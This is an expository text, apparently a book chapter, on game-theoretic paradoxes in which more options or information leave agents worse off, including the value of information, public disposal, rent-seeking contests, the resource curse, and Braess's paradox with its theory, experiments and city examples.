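Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in almost every game, some small change gives a player more information but leaves that player worse off, unless the analyst restricts which changes are allowed. Small changes in a signal's noise affect both the amount of information and the payoff, and unless these always move together, some change increases the information and lowers the payoff. The result is partly a consequence of measuring information with a single number. They acknowledge Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz's earlier objection that such measures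 can give more information a negative value even for a lone decision-maker, because a signal can score higher while being less useful for the decision at hand.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual comparison between an informed and an uninformed player is mistaken because it compares equilibria of two separate games, and in the second game everyone knows that the player is better informed. Neyman instead puts both situations inside one larger game, in which the other players don't learn which situation holds. He shows that if only one player's information improves in this larger game, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. The earlier table has this structure, since Column is unsure whether Row has B, and having B adds 1 in both columns.

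Neyman's result separates the benefit of knowing something from the harm of rivals knowing that you know it. The second firm can still end up worse off, because firms can often see what their rivals are able to observe.

An outsider may control who learns what in a game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call such a person the maven and define the value of the maven's information by the outcomes the maven can bring about by passing it on. Suppose a maven knows whether Row has B, and Column thinks the probability is 0.4. Without the maven, Column plays L and gets 1.2 on average. If Column knew the truth, it would play L against T and R against B and average 1.6, so it would pay up to 0.4 to learn it. A Row who has B would pay up to 3 to keep the maven quiet.

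### Public news that destroys insurance

Sometimes information benefits nobody even though everybody receives it. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) describes identical people who each own 100 units of corn now and will own either 200 or 80 next year, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. They can trade claims to next year's corn before they know which it will be. Each person's utility, the logarithm of corn now plus the expected logarithm of corn next year, is 9.537.

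If one person secretly learns which of two possible years is coming, they can sell claims to corn in the year that won't happen and buy claims to corn in the one that will. Their expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210, or to 10.883 if they also speculate on the price change when the news gets out. If everyone learns the news, prices adjust at once, everyone keeps what they already had, and utility stays at 9.537. People would spend real resources to get the forecast first, although the community gains nothing from it.

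Public forecasts do help in Hirshleifer's model when people can use them to decide what to produce. If people can plant some of today's corn for a harvest in one of the two possible years, they can use a public forecast to choose which harvest to prepare for.

*The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2002) credits Hirshleifer with showing that better public information can make traders worse off on average. This happens when people would otherwise have insured one another. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one farmer harvests 160 units of corn in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, while another has the opposite luck. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 100 every year. If a reliable forecast arrives before they can agree, the farmer expecting 160 has no reason to share. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of 160 or 40 is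 worth only as much as 80 for certain, so the forecast makes each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 20 units of corn.

Neither farmer can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because the lucky farmer has heard it too and the insurance works only if neither farmer knows the forecast.

### When public disposal restores the guarantee

Let W(e) be an agent's equilibrium utility when everyone knows that it has the endowment e and nobody can throw anything away. Row's case shows that W can fall as the endowment grows. Now let the agent discard part of its endowment publicly and irrevocably before anyone else acts, and suppose that what happens afterwards depends only on what remains. By discarding down to e′, the agent gets W(e′). Its value from starting with e is therefore

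G(e) = max{W(e′) : 0 ≤ e′ ≤ e}.

G never falls as e grows. The proof is the same as for disposal value, with equilibrium utility replacing utility from a fixed holding. If there are several equilibria, W must be the utility in the one that actually follows, and which one follows must also depend only on what remains after disposal.

For example, suppose a village harvests e sacks of grain, and raiders can attack and take half. An attack costs the raiders the equivalent of 50 sacks, so they attack only if e is above 100.

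| Harvest | Village keeps, without disposal | Village keeps, with public disposal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 75 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 240 | 120 | 120 |

If the village harvests 150 sacks, it burns 50 where the raiders can see the smoke, to avoid a raid. If it harvests 240, it is better off accepting the raid. A trader who can destroy part of a harvest before the market opens has a similar choice.

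Secret disposal gives no such protection. If the village burns grain in secret, the raiders still come and the village has lost the grain for nothing. In the two-player game, if Row secretly gives up B, Column still plays R and Row gets 0. Reversible disposal also fails. If the village has only buried its 50 sacks, raiders who suspect this will come looking for them. Similarly, if Row can get B back after Column has chosen L, Row will do so, and Column will expect it.

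The proof also assumes that the other agents' endowments stay fixed, and this fails when several agents discard at once. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who negotiate by post and can each sign a binding final offer before hearing from the other. If both sign, their offers conflict and there is no sale. Suppose the sale is worth 10 in total. If neither signs, they split it 5–5. If only one signs, that one gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both sign, both get 0. In one equilibrium only the buyer signs, and in another only the seller does. In a third, each signs with probability 0.6.

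In that equilibrium, each bargainer gets 3.2 on average from either choice, compared with 5 when neither can commit. Because both sides can commit, 36% of the sales fail. The ability to give up options is itself an extra option, and here it hurts both players.

Finally, an agent can dispose of a harmful resource only if it owns it. In Braess's paradox, the many-player version of Row's problem, no single driver can close the new road. Similarly, no farmer can withdraw a weather forecast that everyone has heard. The same problem arises with a country's oil revenue if no person or group can credibly put it out of the others' reach.

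### Wealth that others fight over

When people compete for wealth, they use up some of it in the competition. The standard model is the Tullock contest, in which each of n players spends effort xᵢ and wins a prize worth R with probability xᵢ/X, where X is the total effort. Player i's expected payoff is R·xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

Each player adds effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly one unit, which means R(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. If all players choose the same effort x, then X = nx and the condition gives x = R(n − 1)/n². Each player wins R/n on average and spends x, so each keeps

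R/n − R(n − 1)/n² = R/n².

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 and keeps 25, so the contest wastes half the prize. With ten players, each spends 9 and keeps 1, so the contest wastes 90%. A bigger prize still makes every player better off, because doubling it doubles what each player keeps as well as the waste.

Information is less reliably useful in these contests. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) examines whether contestants gain from learning more before they compete when the cost of effort depends on luck. The answer depends on how sharply the marginal cost of effort rises. If a standard measure of this curvature increases with effort, public information never hurts the contestants, and if it decreases, public information never helps them.

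A windfall can lose its whole value if outsiders are free to join the contest for it. Suppose anyone can earn 1 in an ordinary job but must give it up to compete. If n contestants compete for a prize R, each nets R/n², so people keep joining until R/n² = 1. A prize of 100 attracts 10 contestants and a prize of 400 attracts 20, but in both cases each contestant ends up with 1, the same as in the job. The windfall makes people poorer only if those who leave ordinary jobs also harm the people who stay.

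### How a windfall can lower total income

Torvik's *Natural resources, rent seeking and welfare* (2002) models how extra resource income can do harm through rent seeking, which means using time to capture existing income instead of producing more. Entrepreneurs choose between running modern firms, which pay part of their sales in taxes or bribes, and competing for those payments and for the country's resource income. A modern firm has a fixed cost but produces more per worker than traditional production of the same goods, so it becomes more profitable as its sales grow.

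When resource income rises, some entrepreneurs close their firms to try to capture it. Their workers return to less productive jobs, and the economy loses output equal to the closed firms' profits. Entrepreneurs switch until both activities pay the same, so at this stage the lost output cancels the windfall. But the resource sector also supplies goods, which reduces demand for the remaining modern firms' goods. Their profits fall, more entrepreneurs leave, and total income ends up lower than before the windfall.

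Torvik's equations give the size of the loss. Let L be the number of workers, F the number a modern firm needs before it can produce anything, a the output of each further worker, t the share of sales paid in taxes or bribes, and R the resource income. Output outside the resource sector is then

y = a(L − F − R)/(1 + at).

With L = 10, F = 1, a = 2 and t = 0.1, total income without resources is 15 and about 23% of entrepreneurs are rent seekers. With R = 1, other output falls to 13.33 and total income to 14.33, while the share of rent seekers rises to about 41%. Workers' wages don't change, so entrepreneurs bear the entire loss, and even those who capture the windfall earn less than before.

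The result depends on modern firms becoming more profitable as they sell more. Torvik shows that if production has constant returns, the whole windfall is wasted, as in the contest with free entry. With decreasing returns, a windfall raises total income. The mechanism also fails if rent seeking doesn't use scarce talent, because no production is lost when people take it up.

Lane and Tornell's *The Voracity Effect* (1999) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the supply of talent. In its model, several powerful groups can all draw on the economy's capital through the government budget and move what they take to a less productive sector where the others can't reach it.

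A simplified version shows why a windfall can then slow growth. Suppose three groups share capital that earns 10% a year, while hidden capital earns 4%. Each group leaves capital in the shared pool only if it earns at least 4% there after the other two take their cut. In equilibrium, each group takes 3% of the pool a year, because 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. Together they take 9%, so the pool grows by 1%.

Now a windfall raises the return on shared capital from 10% to 12%. Each group would do better leaving its capital in the pool unless the other two together took 8%, so each group's take rises from 3% to 4%. Total withdrawals rise by 3 percentage points, more than the 2-point windfall, and the pool stops growing. With seven groups, the same windfall would lower growth only from 3% to about 2.7%. This matches Lane and Tornell's finding that spreading power among more groups makes growth faster and less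 sensitive to shocks.

In Torvik's model, making modern firms more productive draws entrepreneurs back into production and raises income by more than the direct gain. In Lane and Tornell's model, however, higher productivity can slow growth because the groups have more to take.

### Evidence on the resource curse

The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil, minerals or similar resources tend to grow more slowly as a result. Comparing countries is a weak test of this because they differ in many other ways. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, avoid part of this problem by comparing places within Colombia during its civil war. World coffee and oil prices changed for reasons that had little to do with any one Colombian municipality, so Dube and Vargas could test whether violence changed more in places that depended on the product whose price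 had changed.

The contest model could explain why the two products might have different effects. If each unit of effort costs w, for instance because a fighter gives up a wage, each side's effort becomes R(n − 1)/(n²w), so fighting depends on the prize R relative to the wage w. Coffee takes a lot of labour to produce, so a higher coffee price raises w, whereas oil takes little, so a higher oil price mostly raises R.

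In Dube and Vargas's 2007 draft, violence rose disproportionately in coffee-growing municipalities when coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, because lower wages made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. Higher oil prices increased conflict in the oil region by enlarging local government budgets, which gave armed groups more to take. A windfall thus had opposite effects depending on whether it raised wages or the budgets that armed groups could seize.

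This is good evidence that contestable wealth attracts violence where armed groups already exist. It is weaker evidence on whether oil makes a whole country poorer, because comparisons between municipalities leave out benefits and costs that the whole country shares.

Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies and found weak overall support for the resource "curse". They adjusted for differences in method and for publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish striking results more readily than dull ones. About 40% of the papers found that resources had a negative effect on growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a positive one.

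In an earlier version of the analysis, Havranek and colleagues used 402 estimates from 33 studies and identified three choices that best explain why studies disagree: whether researchers let the effect vary with the quality of a country's institutions, whether they control for investment, and whether they separate types of resource. Controlling for investment matters because a windfall might slow growth by discouraging investment, and a study that holds investment constant will miss that part of the harm.

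A larger meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017), covers 1,419 estimates from 69 studies. It finds a mild resource curse, and only in developing countries. Where institutions are strongest, the curse disappears and resources may even help.

Extending Torvik's model can show why institutions might matter this much. Suppose rent seekers can compete for only a fraction f of the resource income, and the rest goes directly to households. In the numerical example, other output becomes (9 − f·R)/0.6, so each unit of resource income adds 1 to total income directly and removes f/0.6 of other output. The country gains from the windfall if f is below 0.6 and loses if it is above. In this example, imperfect institutions can prevent the curse if they keep more than 40% of the money out of the contest.

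The mild curse that remains in poorer countries may also be partly a measurement error. *The Paradox of Plenty* finds that how researchers measure natural resources is crucial to explaining why their results differ. One common measure, the share of resources in a country's exports or income, rises when oil output grows but also when factories do badly, so a country can look rich in resources because the rest of its economy is failing.

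## Braess's paradox: how a new road can slow every driver

In the two-player game, Row was worse off with an extra move because Column responded to it. Similarly, a new road can slow thousands of drivers when each loses more time because the others use it than they save by using it themselves. This is called Braess's paradox, after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who published an example in 1968.

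Braess got the idea for the paper from a seminar in Münster the year before, when he was 29, according to Nagurney and Boyce (2005) in their *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*. He didn't know that transport researchers had already defined the two concepts he needed. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated the paper into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

In 1952, John Wardrop described two traffic patterns, the user equilibrium and the system optimum. In a user equilibrium, no driver can arrive sooner by changing route alone, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Drivers who choose for themselves end up in a user equilibrium, which may be slower than the system optimum.

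### Six units of traffic

In Braess's example, 6 units of traffic travel from a start to a destination by a northern or a southern route. A unit might be a thousand cars an hour. Each route has a narrow link, which takes 10x minutes when x units of traffic use it, and a long link, which takes 50 + x minutes. The narrow link comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one.

The two routes are equally good, so each carries 3 units and takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. If one carried more, it would be slower, and some of its drivers would switch to the other.

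Now the city opens a cross link from the end of the northern narrow link to the start of the southern one. The cross link takes 10 + x minutes and lets a driver use both narrow links and skip both long ones. While the new route is empty, it takes 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, so drivers start switching to it.

Suppose y units have switched, half from each old route. Each narrow link then carries 3 + y/2 and each long link carries 3 − y/2, so the travel times are:

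- old routes: 10(3 + y/2) + 50 + (3 − y/2) = 83 + 4.5y
- new route: 20(3 + y/2) + 10 + y = 70 + 11y

The two times are equal at y = 2. Each of the three routes then carries 2 units and takes 92 minutes, which is 9 minutes longer than before the road opened.

The new route takes longer than the original 83 minutes once about 1.2 units are using it. Drivers keep switching to it because the old routes take about 88 minutes by then.

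Everyone's trip takes longer because each driver who switches replaces a long link with a second narrow one. An extra unit of traffic delays everyone on a narrow link by 10 minutes, but everyone on a long link by only 1 minute. Drivers have no reason to consider the delay they cause others.

These figures treat each driver as too small to affect travel times. If the traffic were six actual cars, the first driver to switch would take 81 minutes instead of 70, because that driver's own car would add to the congestion. Switching would still save 2 minutes, and all six drivers would still end up with 92-minute trips.

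### Why no driver can escape

Any driver can ignore the new cross link, but one who does so at the equilibrium still takes 92 minutes, like everyone else. If all the drivers ignored it, each would take 83 minutes, but any one of them could then switch back to it and take only 70.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares Braess's paradox to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does.

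Two conditions of the disposal argument fail here. No driver owns the road, so each can give up only their own use of it. The other drivers also change their routes and crowd the narrow links, and every route includes at least one of those links.

A dispatcher who assigned every car to a route would avoid both problems. The old traffic pattern is still possible after the road opens, so the lowest achievable total time can't rise. This is the same argument as the disposal proof, with traffic patterns in place of bundles. With 6 units of traffic, the dispatcher would leave the cross link empty. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, stress that the paradox can occur only when drivers choose their own routes.

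Braess writes on his website that this situation is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, and that the mathematical reason for it is the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

### How much traffic the paradox needs

The new road helps when traffic is light. Let d be the total traffic. Without the new road, each old route carries d/2 and takes 5.5d + 50 minutes.

When traffic is light, every driver takes the new route. Both narrow links then carry all the traffic, and the trip takes 21d + 10, where d is the amount of traffic. Without the new link, the trip takes 5.5d + 50, so the paradox begins at d = 80/31, or about 2.58.

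Everyone stays on the new route as long as it is no slower than an old one, which would take 10d + 50. That is true up to d = 40/11, or about 3.64. Beyond this point, drivers spread over all three routes. If y units use the cross link, an old route takes 5.5d + 50 + 4.5y and the new one takes 10d + 10 + 11y. These are equal when

y = (80 − 9d)/13.

Each unit of traffic on the cross link adds 4.5 minutes to every driver's trip, compared with having no link. Traffic on the link falls to zero when total traffic d reaches 80/9, or about 8.89. Above that, the narrow links are so slow that nobody wants to use both, and the new road makes no difference.

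| Total traffic | Traffic on cross link | Minutes without link | Minutes with link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 61 | 52 |
| 3 | 3 | 66.5 | 73 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 72 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 83 | 92 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 94 | 96.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

The loss is largest at 3.64 units, where the link raises the trip from 70 minutes to about 86.

Pas and Principio first worked out this range in 1997. Nagurney and Nagurney also describe a 2010 proof that the paradox disappears from any network once traffic grows enough. Zverovich and Avineri's *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* extends the range to four-junction networks where every link has its own linear travel time. In their numerical example, the new link helps below 0.93 units of traffic, hurts between 0.93 and 8.59, and has no effect above that. At 5 units the link lengthens the trip only slightly, from 134.8 to 136.6, whereas at 0.5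 units it shortens the trip from 50.2 to 36.0.

The range also includes cases where a dispatcher would want the road even though drivers who choose their own routes are worse off with it. In the system optimum for Braess's network with 3 units of traffic, one unit takes each route. Drivers on the new route take 51 minutes and those on the old routes take 71, for an average of 64.3. Without the new link, every driver would take 66.5 minutes, so the dispatcher lowers the average by using the road but makes two thirds of the drivers slower.

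Braess anticipated this difficulty. He asked whether one can require somebody to accept a long drive to reduce the average travel time, and he preferred to define the optimum as the pattern whose slowest trip is shortest. With 6 units of traffic, the two definitions give the same pattern.

### The worst case

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) uses a simpler version with one unit of traffic. A narrow link takes time x when x units of traffic use it, a long link always takes 1, and the cross link takes no time. Without the cross link, half the traffic takes each route and every trip lasts 1.5. With it, drivers can replace the long link with a second narrow one, which takes at most 1 even if everyone is on it. Everyone therefore takes both narrow links, and every trip lasts 2.

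The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the user equilibrium divided by the total in the system optimum. It is 92/83, or about 1.11, in Braess's original example and 2/1.5 = 4/3 in the simpler one. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can never exceed 4/3 in a network of any size if each link's travel time is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Closing roads in such networks can therefore never shorten trips by more than a quarter when all drivers share a start and a destination.

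A short proof follows Roughgarden (2007), *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. Let a link carry traffic f in the user equilibrium and g in the system optimum, with travel times af + b and ag + b respectively.

1. Hold every link's travel time at its equilibrium level. All drivers are already on their fastest routes at those times, so moving them to the optimal pattern can't reduce the total. The sum of (af + b)f over all links is therefore at most the sum of (af + b)g.
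2. Split (af + b)g into (ag + b)g and a(f − g)g. The first part adds up to the total time in the system optimum.
3. The numbers f − g and g add up to f, so their product is at most f²/4. The second part is therefore at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the time that drivers spend on the link in equilibrium.

If E is the equilibrium total and S the optimal one, then E ≤ S + E/4, which gives E ≤ 4S/3.

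Arthur Pigou described a network in 1920 that also reaches 4/3, but without the paradox. One road always takes 1, and the other takes x, the fraction of traffic using it. All the traffic uses the second road and takes 1, although splitting it evenly between the roads would lower the average to 3/4. Drivers overuse the second road, but closing either road would not make the remaining trips any faster.

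The bound is higher when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Roughgarden puts it at about 2.15 when travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, a form transport engineers often use, and the bound grows without limit as the power increases. Roughgarden and Tardos found that if travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, drivers who choose their own routes spend no more total time than a dispatcher would need to route twice as much traffic.

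Braess's paradox also gets worse when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose that in the simple example each narrow link takes no time until it carries half the traffic, then takes longer as traffic grows, reaching 1 when it carries all of it. Adding the cross link then doubles everyone's travel time from 1 to 2. Roughgarden constructed larger networks with n junctions in which closing n/2 − 1 links cuts travel time by a factor of n/2. With 20 junctions, closing 9 links could make trips ten times as fast.

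### Finding the harmful roads

For a given set of open roads, planners can calculate the user equilibrium fairly easily, because Braess showed that it solves a standard kind of minimisation problem. Deciding which roads to close is much harder. A city considering 30 roads for closure has over a billion combinations to compare, and Roughgarden proved that no efficient method can reliably detect the paradox unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

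*Braess's Paradox in Expanders* reports that no efficient method can guarantee a choice of roads closer than a factor of n/2 to the best one in general, or closer than a factor of 4/3 when travel times are linear. Keeping every road open already guarantees 4/3 in the linear case, so no efficient method has a better worst-case guarantee there than leaving the network alone.

These are worst-case results, and a planner with one doubtful road can simply calculate the equilibrium with and without it.

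Another approach is to identify the road layouts that could produce the paradox for some set of travel times. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) presents a way to check this for networks that change over time.

### Networks that are immune

Milchtaich (2006) showed in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* that the paradox cannot occur in series-parallel networks when all drivers are alike and go from the same start to the same destination. These networks are built from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. In every other layout, some travel times produce the paradox.

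A network fails to be series-parallel if two routes use the same road in opposite directions. In Braess's network with two-way roads, one route uses the cross link southwards and another northwards. Milchtaich proved that every vulnerable network contains this four-junction pattern, possibly with extra roads and junctions around it.

The paradox can also occur when an existing road is improved. In Milchtaich's example, the three fast roads take 1 + 6x minutes and the two slow ones take 15 + 2x, where x is the share of all traffic on the road. Everyone uses the three fast roads, and the trip takes 21 minutes. If the cross road deteriorates until it is as slow as the other two, nobody uses it and the trip takes 20 minutes. Resurfacing it would therefore add a minute to each driver's trip.

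Series-parallel networks are immune to Braess's paradox only if drivers are alike, and even then they are not always efficient. Milchtaich imagines visitors to a seaside town who choose a beach on Saturday and again on Sunday. Going to the nearer North Beach costs 2x, where x is the share of visitors there, and going to the more distant South Beach costs 2 + x. Everyone goes north on both days, at a total cost of 4. If half of them went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each visitor's total cost would be 1 + 2.5 = 3.5.

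Suppose the town charges half the visitors heavily for North Beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday. Each visitor goes south on the day they would be charged, so nobody pays, and everyone's cost falls to 3.5. Everyone benefits from having an option made worse on one of the two days. When users can differ in this way, the only networks immune to the paradox are those where every route has a road that no other route uses.

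The paradox doesn't require selfish drivers either. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (2026) lists three conditions for it: several possible routes, delays that grow with traffic, and route choices that ignore congestion in the network as a whole. The paper argues that the paradox also applies to data centres, where a design with fewer paths can perform better. Engineers had assumed it did not, because a data centre's operator fixes the routes in advance.

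### How common the paradox is

Nagurney and Nagurney report that Steinberg and Zangwill, in a 1983 study of general networks with linear travel times, concluded that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not. This conclusion depends on assumptions that Steinberg and Zangwill considered reasonable, so it is not an estimate of how often new roads slow traffic in real cities.

Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in a natural model of large random networks. In almost every such network, closing some set of links reduces travel times by a constant factor at some amount of traffic. *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* extends the result to networks with fewer links.

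This makes it hard to dismiss the paradox as a peculiarity of one four-junction diagram. But the theorem assumes whatever amount of traffic produces the paradox, and in Braess's example the effect of the new road depends on that amount. The same cross link shortens each trip by 9 minutes at 2 units of traffic and lengthens it by 9 minutes at 6. Zverovich and Avineri suspect that a new link more commonly makes no difference. Laboratory experiments and road closures are better evidence about actual drivers.

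Some researchers try to design networks that are less prone to Braess's paradox. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026), for example, proposes organising them in a hierarchy.

### Tolls and advice

A toll can make drivers take into account the delay they cause others. The right toll on a link is its traffic multiplied by the delay that one more unit would cause each user. In Braess's example with 6 units, the system optimum puts 3 units on each narrow link, where another unit adds 10 minutes, so the toll is 3 × 10 = 30. The toll on a long link is 3 × 1 = 3, and the empty cross link has no toll. Counting tolls in minutes, an old route totals 83 + 33 = 116 and the new one totals 70 + 60 = 130. Nobody takes the new route, and the system optimum becomes a user equilibrium.

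But each driver now bears a cost of 116, compared with 92 without tolls. They gain only if the city returns more than 24 of the 33 they pay, in a way that doesn't depend on their route, for instance through lower taxes.

A toll of 13 on the cross link alone would be cheaper for drivers. It raises the cost of the empty new route from 70 to 83, so nobody has a reason to take it and nobody pays the toll. Closing the road has the same effect. The full set of tolls does better when traffic is light. With 3 units of traffic, tolls of 20 on the narrow links, 1 on the long links and 1 on the cross link make every route cost 92, and one unit takes each route. This split is the system optimum, which can't be reached with the road closed.

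*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* considers route recommendations as an alternative to tolls. In Braess's example, advice to avoid the cross link would not shorten trips unless more than two thirds of drivers followed it. If 4 of the 6 units stay on the old routes, the other 2 take the new route, and everyone still needs 92 minutes. If 5 units follow the advice, they need 87.5 minutes and the other unit needs 81. Everyone is better off, but the drivers who ignore the advice gain the most, so it may be hard to keep the others following it.

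### When the number of trips can change

So far the amount of traffic has been fixed, but people travel less when trips take longer. Suppose that in Braess's example, traffic falls by one unit for every 10 minutes added to the original 83-minute trip. After the cross link opens, traffic settles at about 5.3 units and trips take about 90 minutes. The slowdown is smaller than with fixed traffic because some people stay at home, but the new road has also reduced the number of trips.

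With a single group of travellers, if a new link slows the original amount of traffic, a change in the number of people travelling can't make trips faster than before. Faster trips would attract more drivers, and the extra traffic would slow trips further. Similarly, if the link speeds up the original traffic, the extra drivers it attracts can't use up the whole gain.

When several groups travel between different places, it is less clear what should count as a paradox, because a new road might slow some trips while making many new ones worthwhile. Nagurney and Nagurney describe a 1994 paper by Hallefjord and colleagues that raises this problem. In one of its examples, a new link reduces traffic but also slows it down. In another, a supposed improvement lowers the social surplus, the total benefit of all trips minus their costs.

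Drivers can also come from public transport. In the Downs–Thomson paradox, widening a road draws passengers away from a train service that improves as more people use it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Braess paradox* entry treats this as a relative of Braess's case. Extra traffic slows every link in Braess's case, whereas here extra passengers speed up the train link.

Suppose 10 units of commuters choose between driving, which takes 10 + 5c minutes when c units drive, and a train that takes 40 − r minutes when r units ride, because more passengers mean more frequent trains. Five units drive, five take the train, and every trip takes 35 minutes. If the city widens the road so that driving takes 10 + 3.5c minutes, then 8 units drive, 2 take the train, and every trip takes 38 minutes. To get commuters back to 35 minutes, the city would have to widen the road until driving took 10 + 2.5c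 minutes, at which point no one would take the train.

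## Tests of Braess's paradox in laboratories, cities and physical networks

Braess assumed that drivers settle into a user equilibrium and that roads have the kind of travel times the paradox requires. In a laboratory, experimenters can test the first assumption by setting the travel times and observing which routes people choose. The second assumption has to be tested on real roads in cities, where there is much less evidence.

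### Choosing routes for money

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues gave groups of 18 students a simplified version of Braess's network. A narrow link cost each player 10 points for every player on it, a long link always cost 210, and the cross link was free. Without the cross link, nine players should take each route and pay 90 + 210 = 300. With it, the new route along both narrow links is always the cheapest, so all 18 should take it and pay 180 + 180 = 360.

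Players received 420 points each round and kept whatever they didn't spend on the trip, so their predicted earnings were 120 points without the cross link and 60 with it. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three played in the opposite order. After each round, players saw how many had taken each route. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports that the order made no difference. Without the link, players split almost evenly between the two routes. With the link, every player in all six groups was taking the new route by the 40th round.

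Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan, again in groups of 18, but this time they also asked the players which network they preferred. After 40 rounds without the cross link, the players learned about the new network, and 83 said they would rather play on it next, while 61 chose the old one. All the groups then played 40 rounds with the cross link, and every player earned less than before. When asked again, only 10 still preferred the new network. The groups went back to the old one, and their earnings recovered.

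These players did not learn to avoid the new route while it was open, and had no reason to, since a player who went back to an old route alone would have paid 390 instead of 360. They learned instead to vote for closing it. Most of the few who still wanted the link were in groups whose members had both voted for it and offered money towards it, which fits the tendency to stick with a failing project after paying for it.

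The effect of the cross link depends on group size, as Braess's mathematics predicts. At these costs, the link should lower the cost from 260 to 200 for a group of 10, harm a group of 20, and make almost no difference to a group of 40. Rapoport, Mak and Zwick tested all three sizes in an experiment in Hong Kong. Aoki and colleagues report that all twelve groups of 20 converged on the new route, for an equilibrium payoff of 90 points a round, when an even split between the old routes would have given them 180.

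### Richer networks and less information

Players might find the equilibrium only because two routes are easy to think about. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a network with four routes and added two free links, which created two more routes and raised the predicted cost of a trip from 190 to 240. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds with the extra links and then 60 without them, an order that kept players from avoiding the new routes out of habit. After each round, players in five groups saw everyone's choices, while players in the other five learned only about their own route.

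| Average points per round | Predicted, no extra links | Earned | Predicted, extra links | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues, control groups | 100 | 95.5 | 40 | 46.5 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, full information | 100 | 91.0 | 50 | 56.6 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, own route only | 100 | 93.5 | 50 | 62.9 |

With the extra links open, players earned somewhat more than predicted because a few of them stayed on the old routes. This gain shrank slowly as more players switched. In the last ten rounds, about 16 of the 18 players with full information and 15 of those without it were on the new routes. The players without full information earned 11% more with the links open because they were slower to switch. Individual players behaved very differently (in one typical group, one player never changed route and four changed almost every round), but the totals on each route drifted towards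 equilibrium.

The extra links make a trip only 26% more expensive, but they halve players' predicted earnings because players keep what is left of a fixed reward after paying for the trip.

*Network architecture and traffic flows* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2009) tested Braess's paradox alongside the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which widening a crowded road saves no time because it draws traffic from an uncrowded one. Suppose 12 units of traffic choose between a motorway that always takes 30 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 + 4x minutes when x units use it. Five units use the bridge, and it also takes 30 minutes. If the city widens the bridge so that it takes 10 + 2x minutes, those five units need only 20 minutes at first, but others switch until ten units use the bridge and it takes 30 minutes again.

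In experiments by Morgan and colleagues, players' adjustments reduced the early gains from a Pigou–Knight–Downs change. After a Braess change, the adjustments lowered everyone's earnings, as predicted. Total flows were close to equilibrium but deviated from it systematically, and a simple model of trial-and-error learning reproduces the pattern of these deviations.

*The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* reports an experiment on a network in which some parts become cheaper when more people share them. Nine of ten groups reached the best equilibrium of the original network. After the experimenters added a link, many players switched to a new route and the average cost of a trip rose by 37%.

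There is only weak evidence that people can be led to avoid the new route. Romano, Mosso and Merlone (2016), in *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, ran a pilot study with 260 students in Turin, who believed they were playing in groups of eight, although the computer had fixed the other players' choices in advance. Participants avoided the new route more often when the feedback did not invite them to compare themselves with others. When the others seemed to be cooperating, participants took advantage of it and used the new route more. They were playing for a better chance of winning a kilogram of chocolate, and each phase lasted only eight rounds, which is too short for the slow drift seen in longer experiments to appear.

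All these experimenters fixed the number of travellers and chose travel costs that would produce the paradox. The results are strong evidence that people choose routes that leave everyone worse off when the paradox is present, but they can't show whether a particular city's road network contains it.

### Stuttgart, New York and Seoul

Books and articles on the paradox usually cite the same few cities, including Stuttgart. Gisches and Rapoport trace the Stuttgart example to Walter Knödel, who mentioned in a 1969 book that major road improvements in the city centre had not brought the expected benefits. In the popular version, which Nagurney and Nagurney repeat, traffic got worse after the city opened a new road and improved only after the city tore it up. That version is much more specific than Knödel's remark, and neither gives travel times.

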